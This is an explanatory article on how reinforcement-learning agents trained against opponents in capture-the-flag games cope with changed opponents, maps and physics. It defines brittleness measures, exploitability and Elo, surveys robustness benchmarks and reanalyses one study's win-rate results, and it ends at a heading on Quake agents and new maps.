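# How Competitively Trained Reinforcement-Learning Agents Respond to Changes in Their Environment

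## What is a competitively trained agent, and what can change around it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that rates the outcome, and adjusts itself to earn higher numbers later. Whatever it acts on is its environment. A competitively trained agent learns in an environment that contains opponents, so what it learns depends on how those opponents played as well as on the rules. Researchers have trained such agents for Go, poker, StarCraft II, simulated boxing and drone racing. Capture the flag is useful for studying them because it combines movement, attack, defence and teamwork, and its rules are easy to change.

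### One match

*Evaluating Collaborative Autonomy in Opposed Environments using Maritime Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Beason, Novitzky and colleagues, 2024) describes Aquaticus, a version of the game for robot boats. Two blue boats face two red boats on a rectangle of open water. Each team has its own half, with a home base and a flag. A blue boat earns one point if it crosses into red territory and gets close enough to the red flag to grab it. Carrying the flag back to the blue base counts as a capture and earns two more points. A red boat can prevent this by tagging the blue boat, if the red boat is in its own territory and not tagged itself. In the training simulator, it must come within ten metres to make the tag. The tagged boat loses the flag, which goes back to the red base, and must return to its own base before it can continue playing. A boat that leaves the field also counts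 as tagged. *SPLASH!* (2025), a study of how to infer rewards from demonstrations, uses a similar maritime game with a waiting time between tags, so that a defender cannot sit beside its flag and tag continuously. The team with more captures when time runs out wins.

Other implementations of capture the flag differ in ways that affect tactics. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) uses the video game Quake III Arena, where a tagged carrier drops the flag on the spot, either team may reach it first, and a capture counts only while the scorer's own flag is at home. *Evaluating Adaptation Performance of Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Van Stralen, Kim and colleagues; a conference paper dated from LIRA's *Our work on hierarchical RL was accepted to ICRA 2020!*, 2020)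 uses a grid world where a team can also win by eliminating every opponent. Each elimination is random, with odds that depend on an agent's strength, the territory it is in and the number of teammates nearby. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) uses another grid version, which gives players a beam that temporarily removes an opponent after three hits. Because of these differences, a finding from one version needs to be checked again before anyone applies it to another.

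### State, action, policy, reward

The state of a match is its full description at one instant: where the four boats are, which way they point, who holds a flag and who is tagged. A boat's action is a choice of speed and heading. The environment dynamics are the rules that determine the next state from the current state and all the boats' actions. Because chance can affect the next state, these rules are formally expressed as a transition function, which assigns a probability to each possible next state.

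A policy is the learned rule that maps an agent's observations to its actions. In the work discussed here, it is usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. Agents often observe only part of the full state. The boats in *SPLASH!* receive distances and headings to the other boats, the flags and the boundaries, along with tag and flag status. The Quake agents had only a first-person image of 84 by 84 pixels and the game's points.

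The reward is the number that the agent receives after a step. Pyquaticus, the simulator in which teams train agents for Aquaticus, has a default reward of 50 for grabbing a flag, 100 for a capture, 100 for tagging an opponent without a flag, 50 for tagging one that carries a flag, and −100 for driving out of bounds. These are not the points on the scoreboard, and winning the match earns nothing by itself. Training looks for a policy $\pi$ that makes the expected sum of discounted rewards as large as possible:

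$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a later reward counts now. A capture worth 100 that lies 200 steps ahead counts for about 13 with $\gamma=0.99$ and about 82 with $\gamma=0.999$. The same game can therefore favour cautious or bold play by the boat depending on the discount factor, which is not part of the game's rules.

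A Markov decision process models a situation in which a single agent makes all the decisions. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A Markov game extends this to several agents in a shared environment, each with its own reward. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to Lloyd Shapley's stochastic games of 1953 and Michael Littman's work of 1994. A game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs always add up to zero. Beason and colleagues call Aquaticus zero-sum, but its default training rewards do not always add up to zero. Tagging a flag carrier gives one side 50 and the other −100, and leaving the field gives one side −100 and the other 0. Theorems about zero-sum games do not automatically apply to an agent that learned from such rewards.

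### Where the opponents come from

Suppose that the red team follows a fixed policy. From the blue learner's side, red is then simply part of how the world responds. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, write this out by averaging over the opponent's actions. For a finite set of opposing actions $b$, the transition function that the learner faces is

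$$\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{b}\pi_{\text{foe}}(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b)$$

where $s$ is the current state, $s'$ the next one and $a$ the learner's action. The two-player game has become an ordinary single-agent problem with the opponent inside the dynamics. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a StarCraft II project, relies on the same step to reuse single-agent algorithms.

A new opponent can change the learner's odds just as a change in physics would. Suppose a blue boat that crosses the line is tagged 90% of the time if the red defender chases it and 10% of the time otherwise. Against a defender that chases in a quarter of cases, its risk of being tagged is 30%. Against one that chases in three quarters of cases, the risk is 70%, even though the boats' speeds and the rules are the same.

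The simplest opponent is a script, a program whose behaviour a person wrote in advance. Aquaticus supplies four. The easy attacker heads straight for the flag and ignores the other players, while the easy defender circles its own flag. The medium attacker steers around opponents, and the medium defender waits in its territory until an intruder approaches, then pursues it. During training, the agent repeatedly plays against the script, the computer records observations, actions and rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to favour actions that led to higher returns, while the script stays the same. Van Stralen and colleagues varied the opponent by choosing the red team's script at random from three, which made the team wander, patrol its territory or search for a path to the blue flag.

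In self-play, the agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself instead of a scripted opponent. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on an online strategy game, describes the simplest form as a pool of opponents with one member, the current policy. The learner plays a copy of itself, the algorithm updates the network, and the updated network plays itself in the next match. The opponent gets stronger at the same pace as the learner, which *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a card game, calls a "moving curriculum". The drawback is that every update to the learner also changes the environment it is learning in.

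Frozen opponents, whose parameters no longer change, ease that problem. Developers usually create them by saving copies of the learner, called checkpoints. Rho and colleagues add the current policy to a pool every 2,000 updates. They divide 4,096 parallel games into ten groups and give each group one frozen opponent, which they replace every 200 updates. They choose the newest checkpoint with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 and divide the remaining probability equally among the older ones. If the pool held eleven policies and the newest had probability 0.7, each older one would appear 3% of the time. The learner faces fixed opponents for a while, still meets strong recent play, and keeps practising against tactics it abandoned long ago.

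Self-play methods differ largely in how they sample opponents, so knowing only that an agent was trained by self-play tells us little about which opponents it faced. Zhang and colleagues list uniform sampling over all past versions (fictitious self-play), uniform sampling over a recent share of them, and prioritized sampling, which can favour opponents that the learner finds hard. One prioritized rule weights an opponent by $(1-x)^2$, where $x$ is the learner's win rate against it. An opponent that the learner beats 50% of the time is then sampled 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. Developers also mix schemes. In its second training stage, *ShuttleArena* (2026), a badminton simulation, draws 70% of opponents from older checkpoints, 20% from recent ones and 10% from scripts.

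In population training, several agents train together, so each meets varied opponents and teammates. Jaderberg and colleagues ran 30 agents in parallel. Before each match, a matchmaking rule picked players of similar skill, because agents learn little from a one-sided match, and the computer generated a new map. Each agent learned from its own internal rewards for thirteen kinds of game event. The system periodically compared two agents. If one was clearly weaker, it copied the stronger one's network, internal rewards and training settings, and the system then randomly raised or lowered some of these by 20%. Reinforcement learning improved play under a given set of internal rewards, while selection favoured the rewards that led to wins. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes league training, which gives members of the population different roles: main agents play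 against themselves and the whole population, main exploiters look for the best response to the main agents, and league exploiters train against all earlier members of the population.

### Three things called adversarial training

All these schemes are "adversarial" in the everyday sense that an opponent is trying to win. The robustness literature uses the same word for two other procedures, which causes much confusion.

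An opponent in a game must act within the rules. A red boat can chase, block or wait, but it cannot change the wind or tamper with the blue boat's sensors. Training against red boats can support the claim that the blue agent is hard to beat, at least for opponents like those in the training pool.

An adversary that disturbs the dynamics has different powers. It may push the hull, change the friction or corrupt a motor command after the agent has issued it, and its own objective is to make the agent do badly. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, treat this as a worst-case problem, which in simplified form reads

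$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\delta\in\Delta}\ J(\pi,\delta)$$

where $\delta$ is a disturbance and $\Delta$ the set that the designer permits. The choice of $\Delta$ carries most of the weight. If it is too small, the agent never meets the trouble that awaits it. If it is enormous, the agent must prepare for absurd conditions, and in the limit, Schott and colleagues argue, it ends up giving every action equal probability. A claim that an agent will cope with a heavier boat or rougher water depends on training of this kind, or on some other exposure to varied physics.

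The remaining procedure alters the numbers that enter the network. The adversary replaces an observation $x$ with a nearby $x'$, subject to a limit such as $\lVert x-x'\rVert\le\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ caps the size of the alteration. The true state of the boats and water stays the same, so the alteration does harm only if it changes the agent's action, whereas a push on the hull changes the course of the match whatever the agent does next. Claims about noisy sensors or doctored camera images rely on observation training. The definitions don't guarantee that protection against a disturbed observation, a disturbed hull or a clever opponent carries over to either of the others, so experiments have to establish whether it does.

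### What can change

An agent trains in the source environment and is tested in a changed one, called the target environment. Van Stralen and colleagues built their game so that an experimenter can alter the transition and observation dynamics, agents' capabilities such as speed and strength, or a team's control policy. Starting conditions, actions and rewards can also change.

| Change | Example in capture the flag | What it alters formally |
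|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | A current pushes every boat sideways | The transition function |
| Agent capabilities | Red boats become faster | The transition function, through some agents only |
| Map or starting state | Walls or bases move; a boat starts closer to the flag | The layout or the distribution of first states |
| Available actions | A jammed rudder rules out left turns | The action set |
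| Opponent policy | A red defender stops circling and starts chasing | The transition function that blue faces, with the physics intact |
| Reward | A grab no longer earns a point | The reward function |

Some changes can be classified in more than one way. A jammed rudder counts as a smaller action set if the software blocks the command, and as new dynamics if the agent can still order a left turn but the boat goes straight. Adding an action is harder than removing one. The Quake agents chose among 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging, and a frozen network of that type has no output for an additional one.

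"A new map" is also ambiguous. Jaderberg and colleagues generated a map for every match and reserved some random seeds for evaluation, so the test maps were new to the agents but came from the same generator as the training maps. If that generator never produced bridges or one-way doors, a map that had them would be a much larger change.

A change of reward is unlike everything else in the table. Once training has ended and the policy is frozen, the probability of any course of play is

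$$p(s_0,a_0,s_1,\dots)=\rho(s_0)\prod_{t}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,\tilde P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

where $\rho$ gives the probabilities of the starting states and, for simplicity, the agent observes the full state. No reward appears in it. A boat that makes four grabs and one capture scores six points under the Aquaticus rules; if the organisers abolish the point for a grab, the same boat on the same course scores two. It has not become worse at anything. Schott and colleagues leave reward changes out of their treatment of robustness for this reason: the reward function does its work during training. Start a new training run with the new reward, however, and a different policy may well come out.

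Changing the reward or scoring can also change the agent's observations, the game's dynamics or the opponents' policies. The Quake agent takes its previous reward as an input, so altering that signal during play is a change of observation, and the agent's actions could change with it. A rule that ends the match at the first capture changes the dynamics because it cuts the game short. If the opponents retrain under the new reward, the frozen agent faces new opponent policies.

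These changes matter because developers seldom want an agent only for the game in which it trained. Training robots on real hardware, for example, is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so engineers train a policy in a simulator and then transfer it, but the simulator never reproduces friction, mass and motor response exactly. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that its policies, tested only in simulation, may behave differently in the real world because of sensor noise, disturbances and dynamics that the simulator omits. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses one such omission by modelling the downwash between drones in close flight before testing its policies in real races. For the Aquaticus boats, moving from Pyquaticus to open water introduces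 wind, waves and other teams' strategies at the same time. If a boat then plays badly, developers cannot tell from the final score alone which of these changes caused it.

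## How is brittleness measured?

A policy is brittle if it loses much of its performance after a small or moderate change in its environment. Experimenters test for this by changing one thing at a time, so that they know what caused any loss, and comparing scores before and after the change. The result depends heavily on which score they use and which players are allowed to keep learning after the change.

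### Drop, recovery and steady state

Van Stralen and colleagues trained a blue team until its win rate levelled off, after about 150,000 episodes, and then made the red agents faster, slower, stronger or weaker. Blue then kept training in the changed game. Three numbers describe the curve of win rate against training episodes. The immediate drop is the fall in win rate before further training has had any effect. The steady-state performance is the win rate at which the curve flattens again. The recovery time is the number of training episodes blue needs to bring its win rate within 2% of that level.

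Suppose blue's win rate falls from 0.80 to 0.50, an immediate drop of 0.30, and later settles at a steady state of 0.60. The "2%" in the definition of recovery could mean either 2% of the steady state or two percentage points. Recovery ends when the win rate reaches 0.588 under the first reading and 0.58 under the second.

The immediate drop matters most to someone who cannot retrain their agents, such as a team whose boats are already on the water. The drop can be negative, since blue may win more often against a weaker red team.

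Recovery time is easier to misread because it is measured against the learner's own final level. Suppose one learner climbs from 0.40 to 0.50 in ten episodes and stays there, while another passes 0.50 in the same ten episodes but takes ninety more to settle at 0.80. The first has a much shorter recovery time, though it was never ahead. Van Stralen and colleagues report no recovery time when retraining failed to raise a method above its level just after the change, so an average over the remaining cases would make a method that often fails to recover look better than it is. The 2% margin is also narrow. Most of their repeated runs ended within a couple of percent of the mean, so chance variation between runs is about as large as the margin.

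"Recovery" can also mean something that happens within a single match, without any learning. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define two scores for a fixed policy $\pi$, with perturbations $u$ drawn from a set $\mathcal U$:

$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal U}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\rho_0}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,u}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

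$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal U}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_u\sim\rho_u}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=t_u}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

In a robustness test, the episode starts normally, from the distribution $\rho_0$, and the perturbation acts throughout. In a resilience test, the episode starts at time $t_u$ in a state $s_u$ that the perturbation has already caused, and the perturbation then stops. For example, a wind that blows for the whole match tests a boat's robustness, while a single gust that leaves the boat in a corner, facing the wrong way, tests its resilience. Li and colleagues found some policies that were robust but not resilient, and others that were resilient but not robust.

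### A harder game or a brittle policy

A fall in win rate is not enough to show that a policy is brittle. If the red boats become twice as fast, even the best possible blue team will probably win less. Retraining helps to separate the two explanations. Let $W_0$ be blue's win rate in the source environment, $W_1$ the frozen policy's win rate after the change, and $S$ the win rate after retraining in the changed game. Then

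$$W_0-W_1=(W_0-S)+(S-W_1)$$

The first bracket estimates how much harder the game has become. The second is the loss that training can recover, and only this part counts as the policy's failure. With the invented figures 0.80, 0.50 and 0.60, the total loss of 0.30 splits into 0.20 from difficulty (0.80 − 0.60) and 0.10 of recoverable loss (0.60 − 0.50).

Splitting the drop into these two terms also reveals failures that the drop alone can hide. Suppose the organisers make the game easier for blue by moving the red flag closer to the centre line. Blue's win rate falls from 0.80 to 0.70, but a retrained policy would reach 0.90. The drop is 0.10, while the difficulty term is −0.10 and the recoverable loss is 0.20. Even if a policy's win rate stays at 0.80, its recoverable loss is 0.15 if a retrained policy would reach 0.95.

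$S$ is the least reliable term because it is only an estimate of what is achievable. It depends on the learning algorithm, the length of training, random variation between runs and how much of the agent may change. For example, Van Stralen and colleagues' hierarchical agents retrain only a controller that chooses among fixed attacking, scouting and defending sub-policies, and they generally settled at a slightly lower level than a plain network that could change throughout. If a longer run raised $S$ from 0.60 to 0.70 in the first example, the split would become 0.10 and 0.20 even though the frozen policy had not changed. Training can fall short of the best possible policy but cannot exceed it, so $S-W_1$ tends to understate the recoverable loss and $W_0-S$ tends to overstate the difficulty.

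$W_0$ has a similar problem. If the original training stopped too early, more practice would have raised the win rate even in the source environment. A control run that continues there for the same number of episodes shows how much of the apparent recovery comes from extra practice.

### Which side may adapt

Both $W_1$ and $S$ depend on what the opponents do after the change. An experimenter can freeze or retrain either side, and each combination measures something different.

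| Blue | Red | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Frozen | What happens right after the change, before anyone adapts? |
| Retrained | Frozen | How much can blue regain against the same opponents? |
| Frozen | Retrained | How does the old blue policy fare against opponents who know the new conditions? |
| Retrained | Retrained | How has the game itself changed? |

When both teams' policies are frozen, a change that harms both teams can leave the win rate unchanged. Suppose that two equal teams average six captures each per match in still water and one each in a strong current. Blue's win rate may be 50% in both conditions, even though both policies perform far worse in the current. Recording captures, tags and boundary violations as well as wins would reveal the decline.

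Retraining blue against a frozen red team creates a different problem, because blue may learn to exploit red's new mistakes. In the current, a frozen red defender might drift away from its flag, and a retrained blue attacker would soon learn to use the gap. $S$ would then be high partly because red is brittle. Van Stralen and colleagues avoided some of this by using scripted opponents whose speed and strength they changed, but a script can also be badly suited to new conditions.

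An experimenter can retrain red in two ways while blue stays frozen. Red can train in the changed game against copies of itself and meet the old blue policy only in the test, or it can train directly against the frozen blue policy. In the second case, red will learn to exploit weaknesses that blue had before the change. To attribute blue's loss to the change, the experimenter then has to train a similar opponent against blue in the source game and compare the two results.

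In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained AlphaZero, a program that learns board games through self-play, from scratch on each of nine chess variants with small rule changes. They wanted to see whether the variants were balanced and what tactics strong players would use. Both sides were trained under the new rules, so the experiment does not measure how brittle a policy trained on ordinary chess would be.

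### New maps and unfamiliar opponents

When the change is a new map, researchers usually report the generalization gap. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* defines it as the absolute difference between performance on the training maps and on 100 maps held out from training. For capture the flag, performance is measured by reward. Win rate would not have revealed a gap, because both teams came from the same population and would win about equally often on any map.

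An agent with a small gap can still play very poorly. An agent that scores 90 on its training maps and 70 on new ones has a gap of 20, while an agent that scores 30 on both has none. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a policy that acts at random will probably have a gap of about zero, and recommends reporting test performance first, with the gap as a supplement. A difference in difficulty between the training and test maps can also produce a gap, even if the agent isn't brittle. For example, if a single training map offers more points than the average test map, even a perfect player would score lower on the test.

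The usual test with unfamiliar opponents is cross-play, in which agents from separate training runs play with or against each other. In the capture-the-flag version, two agents from one population face two from another, first on a map that both trained on and then on maps new to both. The cross-play win rate shows whether an agent that beats its own training partners loses to unfamiliar opponents. However, it covers only the opponents in the pool, and because it is a relative score, it cannot show a decline that both teams share.

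With many populations, a table of win rates for every pair becomes hard to read, and researchers often condense it into Elo ratings, a system from chess. The expected score of player $i$ against player $j$ depends on the difference between their ratings $r_i$ and $r_j$:

$$E_i=\frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}$$

A player's expected score $E_i$ is 0.5 against an equally rated opponent and about 0.76 against one rated 200 points lower. After each match, player $i$'s rating changes by $K(s-E_i)$, where $s$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and the opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction. In the study of population and environment diversity, each pair of populations played 100 matches. Every rating started at 1000, $K$ was 2, and the updates were repeated until the ratings settled. With $K=2$, a player rated 200 points above its opponent gains about half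 a point for a win and loses about one and a half for a defeat.

Because one player gains what the other loses, the average rating in such a pool stays at 1000. The study rated the same populations separately on training maps and on new maps. If every population had played much worse on the new maps, the average would still have been 1000. A population's rating can therefore fall either because it played worse on the new maps or because its rivals coped better with them. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) avoids this problem by including a program that plays perfectly on small boards and fixing its rating at zero. Capture the flag has no known perfect player, and a scripted team is a poor reference point if the change also affects the script.

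Elo also assumes that one number per player is enough to predict every result. If three players always play rock, paper and scissors respectively, they all deserve the same rating, and the ratings can't predict who wins. Adding ten copies of the scissors player to the pool moves rock to the top, though it plays the same as before. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example without a cycle. Agent A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. Under the Elo formula, the first two results imply that A should beat C only about 57% of the time. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) constructs games in which the players have a consistent order of strength but Elo still ranks them wrongly. These failures matter for brittleness because a new map or a new current may change who beats whom without making anyone better overall.

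### The worst possible opponent

Exploitability removes the dependence on a pool. It measures how much a best-responding opponent can gain against a fixed policy, relative to the value of the game, which is the result that perfect play guarantees. For a two-player zero-sum game, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write the shortfall of player $i$'s policy as

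$$v_i^*-v_i\big(\pi_i,b(\pi_i)\big)$$

where $v_i^*$ is the value of the game for player $i$ and $b(\pi_i)$ is the opponent's best response. The sum over both players is called NashConv, and dividing it by the number of players gives the exploitability. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value is 0. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to paper, so the shortfall is 1. One who chooses at random has a shortfall of 0, although that player only breaks even against the one who always chooses rock. Low exploitability is protection against the worst opponent and does not imply many wins against weak ones.

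An agent can do respectably against one strong opponent and still be very exploitable. In Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game, Timbers and colleagues' learned agent lost an average of 0.72 per game to a nearly perfect player. A best response would have won about 2.39 per game, slightly more than a best response could win against an agent acting at random. The nearly perfect player won less because it played safely and did not target the agent's mistakes.

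Nobody can compute the best response exactly in large games such as heads-up no-limit poker, which has around $10^{160}$ decision points. Timbers and colleagues therefore freeze the policy and train an opponent, or exploiter, to beat it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) uses the same approach for Liar's Poker, with a separate exploiter for each position at the table. In its three-player games, one exploiter learned while playing against two frozen copies of the agent.

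A learned exploiter may miss the best response, so its winnings give only a lower bound on exploitability. In chess, Timbers and colleagues' exploiter learned to beat their version of AlphaZero when that agent had trained for 50,000 steps, but not when it had trained for 100,000 or more. They suspect that the exploiter never won a game by chance and so had no successes to learn from. The more heavily trained agents may therefore still have had a weakness. Even exact exploitability doesn't distinguish a strong chess player who loses to one clever line from a player who always resigns, since both are maximally exploitable. Timbers and colleagues suggest also looking at how much training the exploiter needs.

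Exploitability is defined for one fixed version of a game. A policy that no opponent can exploit in still water may be exploitable in a current, because both the value of the game and the best response may change. Measuring exploitability in Aquaticus would also require taking the payoffs from the match result, since the default training rewards are not zero-sum.

### Averages, worst cases and benchmarks

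Testing a policy in one changed environment is seldom enough, and the scores from several have to be combined into a single figure. For example, one hypothetical policy might win 80% of its matches in four kinds of water and 20% in a fifth, while another wins 60% in all five. The first has a better average (68% against 60%) but a much worse minimum (20% against 60%). Which policy is preferable depends on how often the fifth kind of water occurs and how serious a defeat there would be.

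*Robust Successor Features* (2026) criticises worst-case scoring as too pessimistic because it treats the environment as if it were trying to defeat the agent. A compromise is to average the scores from only the worst share of conditions. Over the worst two of the five conditions, the first policy averages 50% and the second 60%, so the second still leads, but by less than it does in the single worst condition.

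A reported worst case is also only the worst of the conditions tested. Li and colleagues sample 50 rollouts with varied physical parameters, such as mass and velocity, and report the lowest score. If one setting in a hundred were disastrous, 50 independent draws would miss it about 60% of the time. A single low score may also be due to sampling error.

Benchmarks for robustness standardise these choices. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than sixty tasks, most of them with simulated robots, and inserts "disruptors" between the agent and its environment. An observation disruptor falsifies the state or reward that the agent receives. An action disruptor alters the agent's command before it takes effect. An environment disruptor changes the physics or the surroundings, for example by lengthening a robot's torso from 0.3 to 0.5, altering the gravity or wind, or adding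 a second robot arm that gets in the way. Disturbances can be random or adversarial, and can act at every step, at intervals or once per episode. One adversary is a large language model, which receives the task, the current state and the reward and returns a false state. It reduced a four-legged robot's performance more than uniform random noise did.

The benchmark has two test procedures. In "post-training" tests, the disruption begins only after learning has ended, which corresponds to measuring $W_1$ with a frozen policy. In "in-training" tests, the agent learns under the disruption and then faces it again. These tests measure how well an algorithm learns in difficult conditions. Gu and colleagues used them for their experiments on robust, safe and multi-agent algorithms. A poor score on an in-training test is not evidence of brittleness in the sense used here, because the agent has already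 practised with the disruption.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, freeze every policy before testing it. They cover 273 configurations, add delays in sensing and acting to the list of disruptions, and grade most changes by severity. For their simulated walking robots, gravity is 10% above or below normal at the mildest level and 40% at the most severe. To compare tasks with different rewards, they convert the mean return $\bar R$ into

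$$100\,\frac{\bar R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}$$

where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are reference returns fixed for each task. Grading by severity made a difference to the result. Algorithms designed for robustness led standard ones by 10.3 points at the mildest level and by 5.1 at the most severe, so a test at one level would have given a misleading idea of their advantage.

Grading the severity of a change requires judgement. In a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, Chen and colleagues put doubling the actuator strength at the most severe level and cutting it to a tenth one level lower. Doubling is the larger change when measured by difference from the original strength (1 versus 0.9), but cutting to a tenth is much larger when measured by ratio (tenfold versus twofold). Anyone who defines brittleness as a large loss after a small change therefore has to choose how to measure the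 size of a change.

Neither benchmark includes a match between two teams trained to win. The multi-agent tasks in *Robust Gymnasium* are cooperative, except for one in which an added arm obstructs another, and those of Chen and colleagues involve walking, handling objects, navigating and driving. For capture the flag, an experimenter has to vary both the physical changes and which teams may adapt. Testing five kinds of change at four severities, with all four combinations of frozen and retrained teams, already takes 80 conditions, 60 of which require new training.

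## What happens to capture-the-flag agents when opponents, maps or physics change?

In simulated capture the flag, researchers have changed the opponents' abilities, the maps and the pool of opponents, usually one at a time. In the 2023 Aquaticus trials, boats running policies trained in a simulator faced several changes at once. The effects range from no drop in performance to losing almost every match, and some of the largest drops have causes other than the change itself.

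### Faster, slower, stronger and weaker enemies

In 2020, Van Stralen and colleagues ran the most direct test of changed dynamics. They put four blue agents against four red ones on a grid and drew each map at random from 2,000 symmetric maps, which favour neither team. After training, they changed the red agents' speed and strength in eight combinations, ran each combination four times and averaged the results.

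The baseline was a single neural network trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The alternative was a hierarchical agent with three sub-policies that had learned in smaller games. The attacking sub-policy trained with two blue agents against four patrolling red ones, the scouting sub-policy with one blue agent against two red ones, and the defending sub-policy with one blue agent against four red ones heading for its flag. After the change, only the controller that chooses among the sub-policies kept learning.

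Van Stralen and colleagues tried one controller that chooses a sub-policy again at fixed intervals and another that can switch an agent to a new sub-policy only when its confidence is high enough. They measured confidence by how strongly the controller's output favours one option over the rest. The table gives their results for the baseline and the confidence-based version.

| Red strength | Red speed | Drop, baseline | Drop, hierarchical | Steady state, baseline | Steady state, hierarchical |
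|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Faster | 0.134 | 0.045 | 0.775 | 0.752 |
| Same | Faster | 0.157 | 0.078 | 0.698 | 0.681 |
| Stronger | Faster | 0.324 | 0.255 | 0.568 | 0.580 |
| Weaker | Same | −0.055 | 0.061 | 0.858 | 0.838 |
| Stronger | Same | 0.117 | −0.003 | 0.924 | 0.837 |
| Weaker | Slower | 0.161 | 0.121 | 0.777 | 0.891 |
| Same | Slower | 0.030 | −0.047 | 0.879 | 0.809 |
| Stronger | Slower | 0.182 | −0.017 | 0.852 | 0.780 |

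The baseline's win rate fell most, by 32.4 percentage points, when enemies were both faster and stronger. The hierarchical agent's win rate fell by 25.5 points under the same change. Across all eight changes, the average drop was 13.1 points for the baseline and 6.2 for the hierarchical agent, which had the smaller drop in seven of the eight.

The baseline's loss of 0.161 against red agents that were both slower and weaker is harder to explain. When red was only weaker, the baseline won slightly more often than before, and when red was only slower, it lost just 0.030. Adding those two effects would predict a small gain. Blue may have learned to time its movements to red agents of a certain speed, but the experiment did not test this.

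### A harder game or a worse policy?

To split these drops into difficulty and recoverable loss, we need blue's win rate in the source game. The table of results doesn't include it, but we can work out an upper limit from the table. The baseline has a recovery time in all eight games, which means that retraining always raised its win rate above the level just after the change. Against weaker enemies at normal speed, its win rate rose by 0.055 immediately after the change and later settled at 0.858. The source win rate must therefore have been below 0.858 − 0.055, or about 0.80.

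Assume that the baseline won 80% of its matches in the source game. Against faster, stronger enemies, its win rate fell to 47.6%, and retraining raised it to 56.8%. Retraining therefore recovered 9.2 of the 32.4 percentage points lost, and the remaining 23.2 are due to difficulty. Against slower, weaker enemies, the win rate fell to 63.9%, and retraining raised it to 77.7%. That recovered 13.8 of the 16.1 points lost, leaving 2.3 due to difficulty. The policy's own failure therefore accounted for a larger loss against the weaker enemies, even though the total drop was smaller.

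Even that understates the failure, because the hierarchical agent settled at 0.891 against the slower, weaker enemies, which shows that a blue team could do much better than the baseline's 0.777. If 0.891 is taken as the retrained win rate, the game had become easier by 0.091, and the frozen baseline's recoverable loss was 0.252. A lower assumed source win rate would move the same amount from difficulty to recoverable loss in both games, leaving the comparison between them unchanged.

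The hierarchical agent had smaller drops than the baseline but settled below it in six of the eight games, though by only 0.02 on average. Van Stralen and colleagues attribute this to the agent's fixed sub-policies, which probably did not suit every new game. After a change, the agent's controller altered how often it used each sub-policy, while the baseline behaved much as before. The researchers suggest that this flexibility explains the hierarchical agent's better adaptation, though they had to estimate the baseline's behaviour from the rewards its actions would have earned under the attacking, scouting and defending schemes.

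Against faster, stronger enemies, the hierarchical agent has a reported recovery time of 1, compared with 46 for the baseline. Recovery time is defined in training episodes, but one episode isn't enough to estimate a win rate, so the unit is probably larger, perhaps thousands of episodes. If the hierarchical agent also started at about 0.80, it fell to 0.545 and had to regain only 0.035, which would partly explain its short recovery time. In other tests, the baseline sometimes recovered faster, and in two games the hierarchical agent never rose above its initial level.

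Van Stralen writes in his master's thesis on the same experiments, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive and Autonomous Decision-Making in Robotics* (2020), that policies suffer "extreme performance loss" in even slightly different environments. His figures are more mixed, with the baseline's results ranging from a 32-point drop to a gain of nearly 6 points. The conference paper describes the changes only as faster, slower, stronger or weaker. Because it doesn't include how much faster the red agents became, we cannot say whether the 32-point drop followed a small change or a large one, or whether it counts as brittleness.

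The opponents were also scripted, both in training and afterwards, so the experiment shows how a policy trained against fixed programs performs when the same programs have different physical abilities. Van Stralen and colleagues did not train an agent through self-play. Such an agent might be no better prepared for a fast red team, because both teams in self-play usually have the same speed and strength.

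### The Quake agents on new maps

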